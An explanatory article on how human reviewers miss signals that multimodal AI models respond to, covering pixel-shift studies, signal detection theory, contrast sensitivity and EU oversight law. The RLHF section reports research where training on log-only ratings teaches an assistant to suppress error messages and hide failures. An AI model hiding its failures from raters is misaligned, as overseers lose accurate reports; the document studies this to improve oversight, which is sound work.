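# Human oversight of multimodal models that respond to signals people cannot perceive

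## What reviewers check, and how a signal can escape them

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images, sound or video as well as text. Organisations that use such models often have people check their answers. A reviewer looks at the picture or plays the recording that the model received, and decides whether the answer fits it. This assumes that the reviewer can perceive whatever the answer depends on, which is not always true. Scientists have measured the limits of human sight and hearing since the nineteenth century, and AI researchers have more recently begun to measure what models respond to.

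In one example from *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) gave a photograph to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small multimodal model from Alibaba, and asked, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answered yes. They then shifted the whole picture two pixels to the left, with the columns pushed off the left edge reappearing on the right, and the model answered no to the same question. Its probability for each answer swung widely from one small shift to the next, so the two answers were not simply close to tied.

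A reviewer who opened the shifted file would see an ordinary photograph. Butterflies are easy to count, so the reviewer might well catch a wrong answer, but nothing in the picture would explain the mistake or help predict the next one. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the shift "barely visible", but this is their own impression, not a result from testing people. Someone who switched between the two versions would probably see the picture jump, but reviewers normally have only one version.

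The butterfly photograph was one of many affected images in the study. Shifts of 4 to 16 pixels changed 8% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and at least one such shift changed the answer for 19% of images. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. Both models are old, but *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same for the small version of the newer Qwen3-VL, where shifts changed the answer for about 17% of images. They turned 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct, so anyone who tracked only overall accuracy would have noticed very little.

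Models do not react to every disturbance. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested recent models on 170 diagrams after JPEG compression heavy enough for people to see the damage. Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 167 exact transcriptions to 153, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash showed no clear effect. Harsher compression hurt 3.8 Flash less, leaving it with 160 exact transcriptions. Because sensitivity varies with the model and the disturbance, reviewers can determine it only by measuring it.

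### What the reviewer's job consists of

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. This oversight can take place during design, while the system runs, or afterwards in an audit.

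Much of the oversight of multimodal models consists of approving outputs, rating answers and auditing past decisions. Reviewers who approve outputs before they take effect rely heavily on their own senses, because examining the input themselves is usually the only check available. When people rate a model's answers, developers use the scores to train it to produce more of what scored well, so a signal that raters cannot perceive can lead to lasting damage. A rater may mark down a correct answer as invented because it reports a detail too faint for the rater to see. Raters also reward the model when it reaches the right answer through a cue it ought to ignore.

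Audits can detect errors caused by signals people cannot perceive, depending on how the auditor works. An auditor who reopens old cases one at a time will miss the signal for the same reason as the person who approved them. Comparing ten thousand decisions with what later turned out to be true does not require looking at the images, though it may show that something is wrong without identifying the cause.

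Reviewers also defer to machines, a tendency known as automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Those radiologists could search the image for contrary evidence, which a reviewer cannot do when the relevant cue is imperceptible.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, self-control, the right intentions, and "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. A reviewer with a working stop button and good intentions can still lack epistemic access if the model responds to a signal the reviewer cannot perceive. Overseers need only enough knowledge for the task, so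 a missed cue matters only when a risk depends on it.

### Two routes from one file

Before an image reaches the model, software shrinks it if it is too big. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, gives the example of a scanned A4 page that shrinks from 1075 by 1520 pixels to 924 by 1307 on the standard setting. This discards about a quarter of the pixels. Claude's software then counts the image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and GPT-6 Astra by default keeps all but enormous images at full size. OpenAI also says that its models do not process file names or metadata, so a cue in an image file must be in the pixels to reach them.

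The image encoder comes next. It turns pixels into numbers, and everything after it, including the answer, is based on those numbers. The patches may contribute to the problems with small shifts. With 28-pixel patches, a two-pixel shift moves two of the 28 columns in every patch into the neighboring patch. Wani and colleagues cite earlier work in which cutting images into patches made encoders more sensitive to changes in fine detail.

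The reviewer starts from the same file as the model but sees an altered version of it. A browser scales the picture to fit a window, the monitor displays it in a limited number of brightness levels, and the eye's optics blur the finest detail. The reviewer's judgement then depends on attention and on what they have learned to look for.

Encoders can retain a lot of information that people would probably overlook. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. In one experiment, they recompressed photographs with six mild JPEG settings, then trained a simple classifier to identify the setting from the encoder's output alone. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with the best encoders trained to match pictures to captions, a type that many multimodal models build on.

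Such traces can also change results. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used each encoder to find the matching shot. An encoder with a nearly perfect score could fall below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. They describe the variations they study as often imperceptible. This is plausible for mild compression, but they did not test whether people could see the variations, and some of the other changes, such as strong sharpening, are probably visible.

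### Four ways to miss a cue

Sometimes the reviewer's screen doesn't show the cue. A viewer that shrinks a large photograph drops detail that the model's copy may keep, and a monitor can merge shades that differ in the file. Better eyesight or more training can't help a reviewer notice a cue that isn't displayed. The fix is to give the reviewer the same pixels the model receives. Anthropic advises developers to resize images before uploading them, so that their copy is exactly the one Claude processes, and it offers a setting that rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them without notice. This advice is meant to keep coordinates aligned, but it also helps reviewers. It does not cover PDF pages, which Anthropic's servers convert to images at sizes the developer cannot control. A reviewer may also see more than the model does, and one who reads the small print on a full-size scan may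 wrongly assume that the model had it too.

A sub-threshold cue reaches the screen and the reviewer's eye, but it is too faint to detect reliably. Strengthening the signal helps, for instance by raising the contrast, enlarging the region, or alternating two versions so that a tiny shift shows up as a visible jump.

An unrecognised cue is one that the reviewer could see but has not learned to notice or interpret. For example, most people cannot tell two similar species of gull apart, even when they have all the visual information they need. They need training or a label pointing to the difference, not more contrast. The best-known possible examples come from medicine. Models can infer some patient traits from scans in which specialists find no sign of them, and it is often unclear whether the specialists cannot see the pattern or have never learned it.

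Other cues, such as ultrasound and infrared light, are outside the range of human senses. An ultrasonic tone is inaudible even when amplified, so equipment has to lower its pitch, just as it has to convert infrared light to visible colours. Someone then has to check that the conversion preserves what the model responds to.

If an organisation trains its reviewers when the fault is in their image viewer, the reviewers will still miss the same cue.

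### What "below threshold" means

Asking people whether they can see a signal is a poor way to find out. Some say yes at the faintest hint and others wait until they are sure, so their answers depend on caution as well as eyesight. The two-alternative forced choice test, or 2AFC, largely avoids this problem. The observer gets two items, only one of which contains the signal, and must say which one it is, even when it feels like a guess. Someone who detects nothing will be right about half the time.

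Repeating the test at many signal strengths and plotting the share of correct answers gives a psychometric function. In a 2AFC test, it usually rises in an S-shape from 50% towards 100%. The detection threshold is the strength at which the curve crosses an agreed level, often 75%. The just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change from a given starting point that an observer detects at a stated rate. It tends to grow with the starting point, so a person who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need about 204 grams to notice a change from 200. Some researchers use 50% detection and others 75% correct, so one person's data will give different thresholds under the two conventions.

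Nothing special happens at the threshold itself. A typical curve looks something like this, where *c* is the strength of the signal, *T* is the 75% threshold and *P* is the share of correct answers:

$$P(c) = 0.5 + 0.5\left(1 - 2^{-(c/T)^3}\right)$$

The exponent sets how steep the curve is, and real values vary with the task and the observer. With an exponent of 3, a signal at 80% of the threshold gives about 65% correct answers, and one at half the threshold gives 54%. At half the threshold, an observer would probably report seeing nothing, but over a thousand trials the small surplus of correct answers would be hard to explain by chance.

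So a sub-threshold cue is not strictly invisible, and in theory a crowd could find it. A majority vote of 101 people, each right 54% of the time and making independent mistakes, would be right about 79% of the time. Doubling the strength of the signal would get one person to 75%, which is a good deal cheaper. (Detection theory has a measure of sensitivity, d′, that makes such comparisons easier.)

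The same test helps to separate sub-threshold cues from unrecognised ones. Untrained observers take it, study labelled examples, then take it again at the same signal strength. A large rise in their scores suggests that they could already see the cue but did not know what to look for. If their scores stay near 50% until someone strengthens the signal, the cue was too faint. Practice also makes people somewhat better at detecting faint signals, so the distinction is not perfectly sharp.

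### What EU law asks of overseers

The current wording of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

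Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to find out whether overseers can perceive what the system responds to. The closest provision is the duty to enable monitoring "in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which a regulator could interpret as requiring this. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the article also generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second person is a good safeguard against carelessness but adds little when the cue is well below the threshold of human vision, because both people's eyes have much the same limits.

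As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By that month, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

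## Detection theory: how much of the available information people use

Signal detection theory measures how well an observer, human or machine, can tell a signal from random variation. Radar researchers did much of the early work on it, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s. The theory reduces each look at an image to one number, the observer's evidence that the signal is present. This number varies from look to look because of noise in the image and in the observer. Over many images without the signal, these numbers form a bell curve. Adding the signal shifts the curve towards higher values, but a faint signal shifts it so little that the curves with and without it mostly overlap.

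The observer also has to decide how much evidence is enough to report a signal. This cut-off is the criterion. Reporting a signal that is present is a hit, and reporting one that is absent is a false alarm. Suppose two reviewers check the same scans for a faint smudge. One reports 31% of the smudges and raises false alarms on 2.3% of the clean scans. The other reports 84% of the smudges but raises false alarms on 31% of the clean scans. The second reviewer seems to have much better eyes, but is only less cautious. For both of them, the signal curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the noise curve. This distance is d′ (d-prime):

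$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A lower criterion raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged.

### One scale for people and models

In a 2AFC test, the observer picks the image with more evidence. The difference in evidence between the two images averages d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two images add up. The observer is right whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

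$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. A d′ of 1 gives 76% correct, so the usual 75% threshold corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95.

Researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms as the criterion moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A 2AFC answer is correct under the same condition, so an AUC of 0.76 and 76% correct in a 2AFC test represent the same performance. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* (2023) converts the proportion correct, P, to d′ using d′ = √2 × z(P), to compare human readers with the best possible reader.

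| d′ | 2AFC accuracy, or AUC | Hit rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 13% |
| 1 | 76% | 26% |
| 2 | 92% | 64% |
| 3 | 98% | 91% |

AUC matches 2AFC accuracy for curves of any shape, but converting either to d′ requires two normal curves of equal width. If the signal curve is wider, a d′ calculated from one pair of hit and false-alarm rates will change with the criterion, and comparing the AUCs directly is safer. A multimodal model that answers only yes or no gives only one such pair. An evaluator who can read the probability the model gave to "yes" can use it as a score and calculate the AUC.

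### The best possible observer

We can learn little about how much a person missed from their d′ alone, so we compare it with that of an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the information in the image. In the simplest case, this calculation takes only a few lines to derive.

Suppose the signal adds a known amount *s*ᵢ to each pixel, and every pixel also has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Let *g*ᵢ be the pixel's value after subtracting the known background. The best decision depends on how much more probable the image is with the signal than without it. The logarithm of that ratio is

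$$\ln\frac{p(g\mid\text{signal})}{p(g\mid\text{no signal})} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i s_i g_i - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

The last term is the same for every image, so the only thing that matters is the sum of *s*ᵢ*g*ᵢ. The ideal observer multiplies each pixel by the signal expected there, adds up the results and compares the total with a criterion. Without the signal the total averages zero, and with it the average is the sum of the squared signal values. The standard deviation in both cases is σ times the square root of that sum. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

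$$d'_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}{\sigma}$$

The detectability of a uniform shift of δ across *n* pixels is δ√*n*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. The total signal grows in proportion to *n*, but the total noise grows only with √*n*, so a program that adds up thousands of pixels can easily detect a shift far too small to see in one.

Noise in real images is often correlated between neighbouring pixels. Abbey and Eckstein (2014), in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, show that the ideal observer for a known signal still computes a weighted sum of pixels, but with weights that account for the correlation. If the signal's position is unknown, the ideal observer has to check every possible position and makes more mistakes.

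### How efficient people are

Efficiency compares an observer with this ideal:

$$\text{efficiency} = \left(\frac{d'_{\text{observer}}}{d'_{\text{ideal}}}\right)^2$$

Squaring the ratio makes efficiency easy to interpret, because the ideal observer's d′ squared is proportional to the number of equally useful pixels. Someone with 10% efficiency performs like an ideal observer who sees only a tenth of those pixels. Tjan, Braje and colleagues explain the measure in much the same way in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise* (1995).

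Burgess and colleagues reported a very high efficiency of 70% in 1981, according to *Contrast discrimination in noise* (Legge, Kersten and Burgess, 1987). Their observers looked for small increases in the contrast of a striped patch about two cycles wide, in noise that did not move and with no time limit. Kersten, working alone, found 30% for a striped patch in moving noise. Efficiency was highest for patches about one cycle wide and dropped quickly as they got wider.

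Efficiency was much lower in other tasks. Legge and colleagues measured about 4% for detecting stripes in moving noise and 8% for comparing the contrast of stripes that were already easy to see. For uniform disks in static noise, one observer reached about 10% and another 14%. At 8% efficiency, a person needs about 3.5 times as much contrast as the ideal observer.

People use even less of the available information when recognising objects. Tjan and colleagues showed people a wedge, cone, cylinder or pyramid in noise, from one of eight viewpoints, and asked which it was. Efficiency was only 3–8%, even though there were four possible answers and the observers had trained on every view. The size of the object, uncertainty about its position and the difficulty of detecting it explained much of the shortfall. Unfamiliarity and the need to group different views of one object mattered less.

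People can also come close to the ideal. Abbey and Eckstein hid a soft bright spot in several kinds of noise, and average efficiency ranged from 35% to 59% when observers knew exactly where the spot might be. It rose to 63–82% when they had to search a square region for it, and was 78–92% when the spot was missing from half the images and observers could report it absent. Efficiency rose because not knowing the position lowered people's accuracy less than the ideal observer's, not because the spot was easier to find.

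Human vision has no single efficiency, and a reviewer's efficiency could be lower than any of these figures. The observers in these experiments knew what the signal looked like, practised on it and usually learned after each trial whether they had been right. A reviewer who approves a model's answers may not know there is a signal to look for.

Neural networks can also fall short of the ideal observer. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, trained a ResNet-18 to detect patterns in simulated camera images and calculated d′ from its hits and false alarms, as one would for a person. For stripes, the network's contrast sensitivity was on average about 3% below the ideal observer's, an efficiency of roughly 94%. For irregular textures, the ideal observer was about three times as sensitive, so the network's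 efficiency was around 11%.

Reith and Wandell trained their network separately for each pattern and contrast, using 300,000 simulated images each time. Their results show what a network can learn from that much training, and a general-purpose model whose training never required it to detect the pattern may do far worse.

### Internal noise and incomplete pooling

Someone can miss a faint signal because their own visual system adds noise, or because they fail to combine all the information the image offers. The two problems can produce the same threshold. To tell them apart, researchers add noise to the image and watch how fast the threshold rises. Legge and colleagues describe the result with an equation that rearranges to

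$$d' = \sqrt{\frac{J\,E}{N + N_{\text{eq}}}}$$

Here *E* is the signal's energy, *N* is the strength of the noise in the image, and *N*eq is the observer's internal noise, expressed as the amount of image noise that would reduce performance by the same amount. *J* is sampling efficiency, the share of the information that the observer combines. An ideal observer has *J* = 1 and no internal noise.

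An observer with *J* = 1 and *N*eq = 2 and another with *J* = 0.5 and *N*eq = 1 both need a signal energy of 2 to reach a d′ of 1 when the image has no noise. With image noise of 4, the first needs 6 and the second needs 10. The added noise reveals that the second observer uses only half the information.

Overall efficiency equals *J* × *N*/(*N* + *N*eq). Experiments with strong image noise (*N*) mostly measure *J*, because the observer's internal noise (*N*eq) is then relatively small. In a computer-drawn chart with no noise, the ideal observer never makes a mistake and everyone's efficiency is zero. For such clean images, the contrast a person needs to see the signal is a more useful measure.

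Showing the same images twice is another way to estimate internal noise. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, Neri (2018) ran blocks of 50 trials in which the last 25 repeated the first 25 in a different order. If an observer gives different answers to identical images, the variation must come from the observer. Estimating the noise from the rate of disagreement requires assumptions, including that the noise adds to the evidence at a late stage. Neri found that this noise was greater at low contrast, where a reviewer already has the most trouble seeing the signal.

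Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016), in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, question whether the added-noise method measures internal noise correctly. The method assumes that the visual system's response rises in proportion to contrast, but the real response rises increasingly steeply at low contrast and levels off at high contrast. They simulated observers whose internal noise was almost the same for coarse and fine stripes. Fitting the standard equation to the simulated results gave about seven times as much noise for the fine stripes, although the cause was a weaker response to them. The equation can still predict a person's thresholds, but its noise term should not be treated as a direct measure of internal noise.

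Baldwin and colleagues found that, after accounting for internal noise, people used the information in tiny striped patches almost perfectly. Each patch was about the size of the area that one cell in the early visual cortex responds to. Efficiency falls when a signal covers a larger area. For a uniform signal in independent noise, the ideal observer's sensitivity grows with the square root of the area, but over a middle range of sizes, human sensitivity grows only with about the fourth root (Meese and Summers, 2012, *Theory and data for area summation of contrast with and without uncertainty*). Within that range, making a pattern's area 16 times larger improves ideal sensitivity fourfold but human sensitivity only about twofold.

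People may rely on whichever small region gives the strongest response and largely ignore the others. Or the brain may add up the responses from all the regions after roughly squaring each one and adding noise. Both explanations predict the fourth-root relationship. Meese and Summers compared ten models with data from three observers, two of whom were the researchers, and only the second explanation matched the main pattern.

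The remedy for low efficiency depends on its cause. A program that averages over a large area can make up for incomplete pooling. Raising the display's contrast can overcome a fixed amount of internal noise, but some internal noise grows with the noise in the image. *A practical approach to the spatial-domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers* (2025) says this second kind can be assumed to dominate in most viewing conditions for medical scans. Raising such a scan's contrast strengthens signal and noise together, so the benefit may soon run out.

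### A quarter of a grey level

Suppose a square of 64 by 64 pixels is brighter than usual by an average of 0.25 grey levels on the usual scale of 256. Image files store whole numbers, so roughly one pixel in four goes up by one level. Each pixel also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 levels, which is 16 times the shift. The ideal observer's d′ is

$$d'_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{0.25 \times \sqrt{64 \times 64}}{4} = 4$$

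The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so a reviewer with an assumed efficiency of 1% has a d′ one-tenth of the ideal observer's, or 0.4. In a 2AFC test, the ideal observer would be right 99.8% of the time and the reviewer 61%. If each sets a criterion that gives 5% false alarms, the ideal observer would catch 99% of the shifted squares and the reviewer 11%.

The reviewer's flags are even less useful when the cue is rare. If 100 images out of 10,000 carry the shift, both observers raise about 495 false alarms. The ideal observer flags 99 of the shifted images, so about 17% of its flags are right. The reviewer flags only 11 of them, so about 2% of the reviewer's flags are right. Someone who followed up the reviewer's flags would probably conclude that there was nothing to find.

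The 1% is an assumption, but the measurements make it plausible. Legge and colleagues found efficiencies of 10–14% for disks that covered about 200 pixels, and this square covers about 20 times as many. If human sensitivity followed the fourth-root rule over that whole range, efficiency would fall by a factor of about 4.5, to 2–3%. Not knowing where to look would reduce it further.

The ideal d′ of 4 depends on the observer knowing the square's size, position and normal brightness. This is rarely the case with an ordinary photograph, where the wall behind the square might be a little lighter. The ideal d′ also depends on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel, but cameras and compression often spread noise over neighbouring pixels. If every block of 8 by 8 pixels shared the same noise value, there would be only 64 independent samples and the ideal d′ would fall to 0.5. A multimodal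 model is not an ideal observer, so its d′ could be anywhere below 4.

A reviewer can make up for low efficiency by pooling cases. Suppose 100 images come from one camera, and either all of them have the shift or none do. If the noise is independent from image to image, averaging the reviewer's evidence multiplies d′ by √100, from 0.4 to 4. Reaching 4 requires a graded score for each image, since counting yes-or-no verdicts would give only about 3.2. A steady bias, such as a monitor that is slightly too dark on one side, does not average out.

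### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, or on their choices between two answers. A rating can depend only on what the rater perceives and already knows, so if two images look identical to the rater, the same answer gets the same rating for both.

Let *v* be everything that the rater perceives, *h* a cue that only the model picks up, and *a* the answer. The rating is *R*(*v*, *a*), with no *h* in it. The model gives answer *a* with probability π(*a* | *v*, *h*). Over all the images that look like *v*, its average rating is

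$$\sum_h p(h\mid v)\sum_a \pi(a\mid v,h)\,R(v,a) = \sum_a \bar{\pi}(a\mid v)\,R(v,a)$$

where π̄ is the model's behaviour averaged over the hidden cue. A second model that ignored the cue and gave the same answers in the same overall proportions would earn exactly the same average rating. Ratings alone therefore cannot penalise a model for treating look-alike inputs differently.

For example, a model might grade the condition of used cars from photographs. For many cars, human raters would accept either a 6 or a 7 out of 10. The model could give a 7 when the photograph contains traces left by an expensive camera and a 6 when it does not, and the raters would have no reason to object.

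The argument is weaker when the rater can see which answer is right. Raters who looked at the photograph of two butterflies would mark "no" as wrong whether or not someone had shifted the picture by two pixels, so training would push the model towards "yes" for both versions. Hidden cues can influence the model's answers most where several answers look equally good to the rater, as with estimates, risk scores and borderline cases.

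Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If each situation always looks the same to the rater, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the behaviour that looks best given what the rater observes and believes. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, and the rater sees only the log. If the rater rarely suspects suppression, a log without error messages looks better than one with them, and training teaches the assistant to hide its failures.

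Even a developer who knew exactly what the rater believes after seeing each log could not always work out the value of each outcome from the ratings. In one example, a successful installation leaves the same log with or without suppression, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two, weighted by the rater's beliefs. Any pair of values with that average fits equally well, however many ratings the developer collects. In another example, the ambiguity disappears, except for an added constant, because the value of a whole sequence must be the sum of the values of its steps.

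In small simulations, Lang and colleagues took the rater's beliefs into account and found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. Developers would find this hard in practice because they rarely know what each rater believes.

Ratings might still contain a trace of a sub-threshold cue. A rater with a d′ of 0.4 and no bias towards either answer would report the cue in 58% of images that have it and 42% of images that do not. Penalties based on these reports would often fall on the wrong images, but the difference between the two rates would become clear over thousands of ratings. In ordinary rating work, though, nobody asks raters about the cue, and such a faint impression may never affect their scores.

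Developers can avoid the problem by using information that does not come through the rater's senses, such as outcome labels, which record what later turned out to be true. If the car-grading model is scored against repair bills, following an irrelevant camera trace will make its grades less accurate and lower its score. But if people with expensive cameras also tend to look after their cars, the trace predicts the bills, and using it will raise the model's score even though the model ought to ignore it.

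Pooled statistics can reveal the camera trace even if no one can see it. Suppose grades have a standard deviation of about 2 points across cars, and the average differs by half a point between two groups of 1,000 photographs taken with different cameras. That gap is more than five times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, differences between the cars in the two groups could also produce the gap, and the comparison is possible only if someone recorded which camera took each picture.

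Instruments can help raters detect the cue. For the 64 by 64 square, a program that averages the pixels reduces the noise from 4 grey levels to about 0.06, so the shift of 0.25 is easy to read as a number. If running this check on every image is impractical, developers can combine a few fully informed ratings with many ordinary ones, as Lang and colleagues also suggest. Someone still has to work out which cue to measure, because a brightness meter will not reveal a two-pixel shift.

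## Measurements of what people can see on a screen

In an image with no noise of its own, a person's chance of seeing a faint pattern depends mostly on the pattern's contrast and on how fine it is. Contrast is the size of a brightness variation relative to the average brightness. For light and dark stripes it is

$$C = \frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}+L_{\min}}$$

where *L* is luminance, the light that a surface sends towards the viewer, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Stripes that alternate between 99 and 101 cd/m² have a contrast of 1%.

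Spatial frequency describes how fine a striped pattern is, in cycles per degree of visual angle (cpd), where one cycle is a light stripe plus a dark one. At a viewing distance of 60 cm, one degree covers about 1 cm of screen, so a pattern with four cycles per centimetre is roughly 4 cpd. Moving back to 120 cm doubles the frequency without changing anything on the screen.

### The contrast sensitivity function

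To measure contrast sensitivity, a researcher shows an observer a patch of smoothly varying stripes, called a grating, and adjusts its contrast to find the detection threshold. Sensitivity is one divided by that threshold, so someone who needs 0.5% contrast to detect the grating has a sensitivity of 200. Repeating the test at other spatial frequencies gives the contrast sensitivity function (CSF).

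Any image, including a photograph, is mathematically a sum of gratings. The National Academies give this as the reason for using gratings, but note that the approach is controversial. In *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, Campbell and Robson (1968) measured thresholds for stripes with several brightness profiles, including smooth sine waves and hard-edged square waves. Over a wide range of frequencies, the threshold depended only on the strength of the fundamental, the sine wave that repeats at the same rate as the stripes. A square wave's fundamental is 4/π times as strong as a sine wave of the same contrast, so hard-edged stripes need about 21% less contrast to be visible than smooth ones.

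*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that contrast sensitivity peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree in many conditions. Sensitivity falls for coarser stripes because of lateral inhibition, in which cells in the retina subtract the light level around them from their own signal. This helps people see objects under uneven lighting, but it also cancels much of a gradual change in brightness. For finer stripes, blur in the eye's optics reduces the contrast before it reaches the retina, and the spacing of the light receptors limits the detail the retina can detect.

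Peter Barten's model of the CSF puts these causes into one equation. The DICOM Standards Committee's *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2026), a standard for medical displays, uses a version of it. For a square pattern with no noise of its own, sensitivity at spatial frequency *u* is

$$S(u) = \frac{M(u)}{k}\left[\frac{2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{X_0^2}+\frac{1}{X_E^2}+\frac{u^2}{N_E^2}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\eta h I}+\frac{\Phi_0}{1-e^{-(u/u_0)^2}}\right)\right]^{-1/2}$$

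*M*(*u*) is the share of the contrast that remains after the optics, and *k* is the signal-to-noise ratio needed for detection, which the standard sets at 3.3. *T* is the time over which the eye adds up light, 0.1 seconds. The next bracket covers the area over which the eye can combine information, which depends on the pattern's width *X*₀ and is limited to 12 degrees (*X*E) and 15 cycles (*N*E).

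The last bracket represents noise. Its first term comes from the random arrival of photons and shrinks as more light (*I*) enters the eye. The factors η and *h* convert that light into the number of photons the eye detects. The other term is neural noise, Φ₀, divided by a quantity that falls towards zero when *u* is far below *u*₀ (8 cpd). This division represents lateral inhibition, which makes the noise relatively stronger for coarse patterns.

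With the standard's constants, a patch two degrees wide and an average luminance of 43 cd/m², a medium grey on many monitors, the equation gives these values:

| Spatial frequency (cpd) | Sensitivity | Threshold contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 167 | 0.60% |
| 4 | 241 | 0.42% |
| 8 | 219 | 0.46% |
| 16 | 102 | 0.98% |
| 20 | 65 | 1.5% |

The calculated peak is near 5 cpd, a little above the usual range. The values describe an average observer who looks straight at the patch with well-focused eyes.

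### What moves the threshold

Luminance has a large effect on how much contrast people need to see a pattern. The DICOM standard's table implies a threshold for 4 cpd stripes of about 3.2% at 0.1 cd/m², 1.2% at 1 cd/m², 0.57% at 10 cd/m² and 0.37% at 100 cd/m². The threshold hardly falls beyond that, reaching 0.33% at 1,000 cd/m². Dim light reduces sensitivity to fine patterns most, so the peak of the CSF moves towards coarser ones.

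*castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements from 18 studies into one model of how sensitivity changes with luminance, size, colour, flicker and position in the visual field. Patterns become easier to see as they get larger, up to a critical area that is smaller for fine patterns than for coarse ones. Sensitivity also falls with distance from the point of gaze. In the model, each further degree multiplies the threshold by a constant factor, which is larger for finer patterns. A reviewer looking at the middle of a picture could therefore miss a faint, fine texture in the corner that they would see if they looked directly at it.

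Lateral inhibition has little effect on colour, so people remain sensitive to broad, gradual shifts in tint, but they are poor at seeing fine colour detail. Ashraf and colleagues cite an estimate that red–green stripes disappear at about 12 cycles per degree, while people can see high-contrast brightness stripes several times finer.

The castleCSF model also applies to changes that affect brightness and colour at once. It multiplies the contrast in each of three channels (brightness, red–green and yellow–violet) by that channel's sensitivity, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. The change reaches threshold when the total is 1. A change at 80% of threshold in both brightness and red–green gives a total of 1.13, so a typical observer should detect it, although neither part would reach threshold alone.

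Sensitivity declines with age because the lens lets through less light, the pupil opens less in the dark, and the nervous system changes. Closing one eye reduces sensitivity by about 30% if both eyes are equally good. Flicker makes coarse patterns easier to see because it weakens lateral inhibition. This is one reason that switching back and forth between two versions of an image can reveal a broad change in brightness.

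The typical error of castleCSF across the 18 datasets is 3.59 decibels, so its thresholds are typically off by a factor of about 1.5, which is close to the normal variation between people. The University of Cambridge's *CSF models as functions of spatial frequency, luminance and area* compares castleCSF with Barten's model on measurements that were not used for fitting. The average error was 2.78 decibels for castleCSF and 3.51 for Barten's model, or factors of about 1.4 and 1.5. In *CSF models as functions of spatial and temporal frequency*, which adds flicker and patterns seen from the corner of the eye, the gap was wider, with errors of 3.33 decibels for castleCSF and 4.50 for Barten's model.

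These errors make both models look more accurate than they are, because the researchers let each dataset's sensitivities move up or down together before scoring the fit. For one 1993 dataset, castleCSF needed an adjustment of 1.66. The models describe the shape of the CSF better than its absolute height, so they can show roughly which cues reviewers might miss. Confirming that a particular reviewer will see a cue slightly above the predicted threshold requires testing that reviewer.

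### Masking: why photographs are different

The thresholds above apply to patterns on a plain background. In a photograph, other detail nearby raises the threshold, an effect called masking. A faint ripple that is easy to see against a clear sky can be invisible in grass. Masking is strongest when the background and the signal have similar spatial frequencies and orientations.

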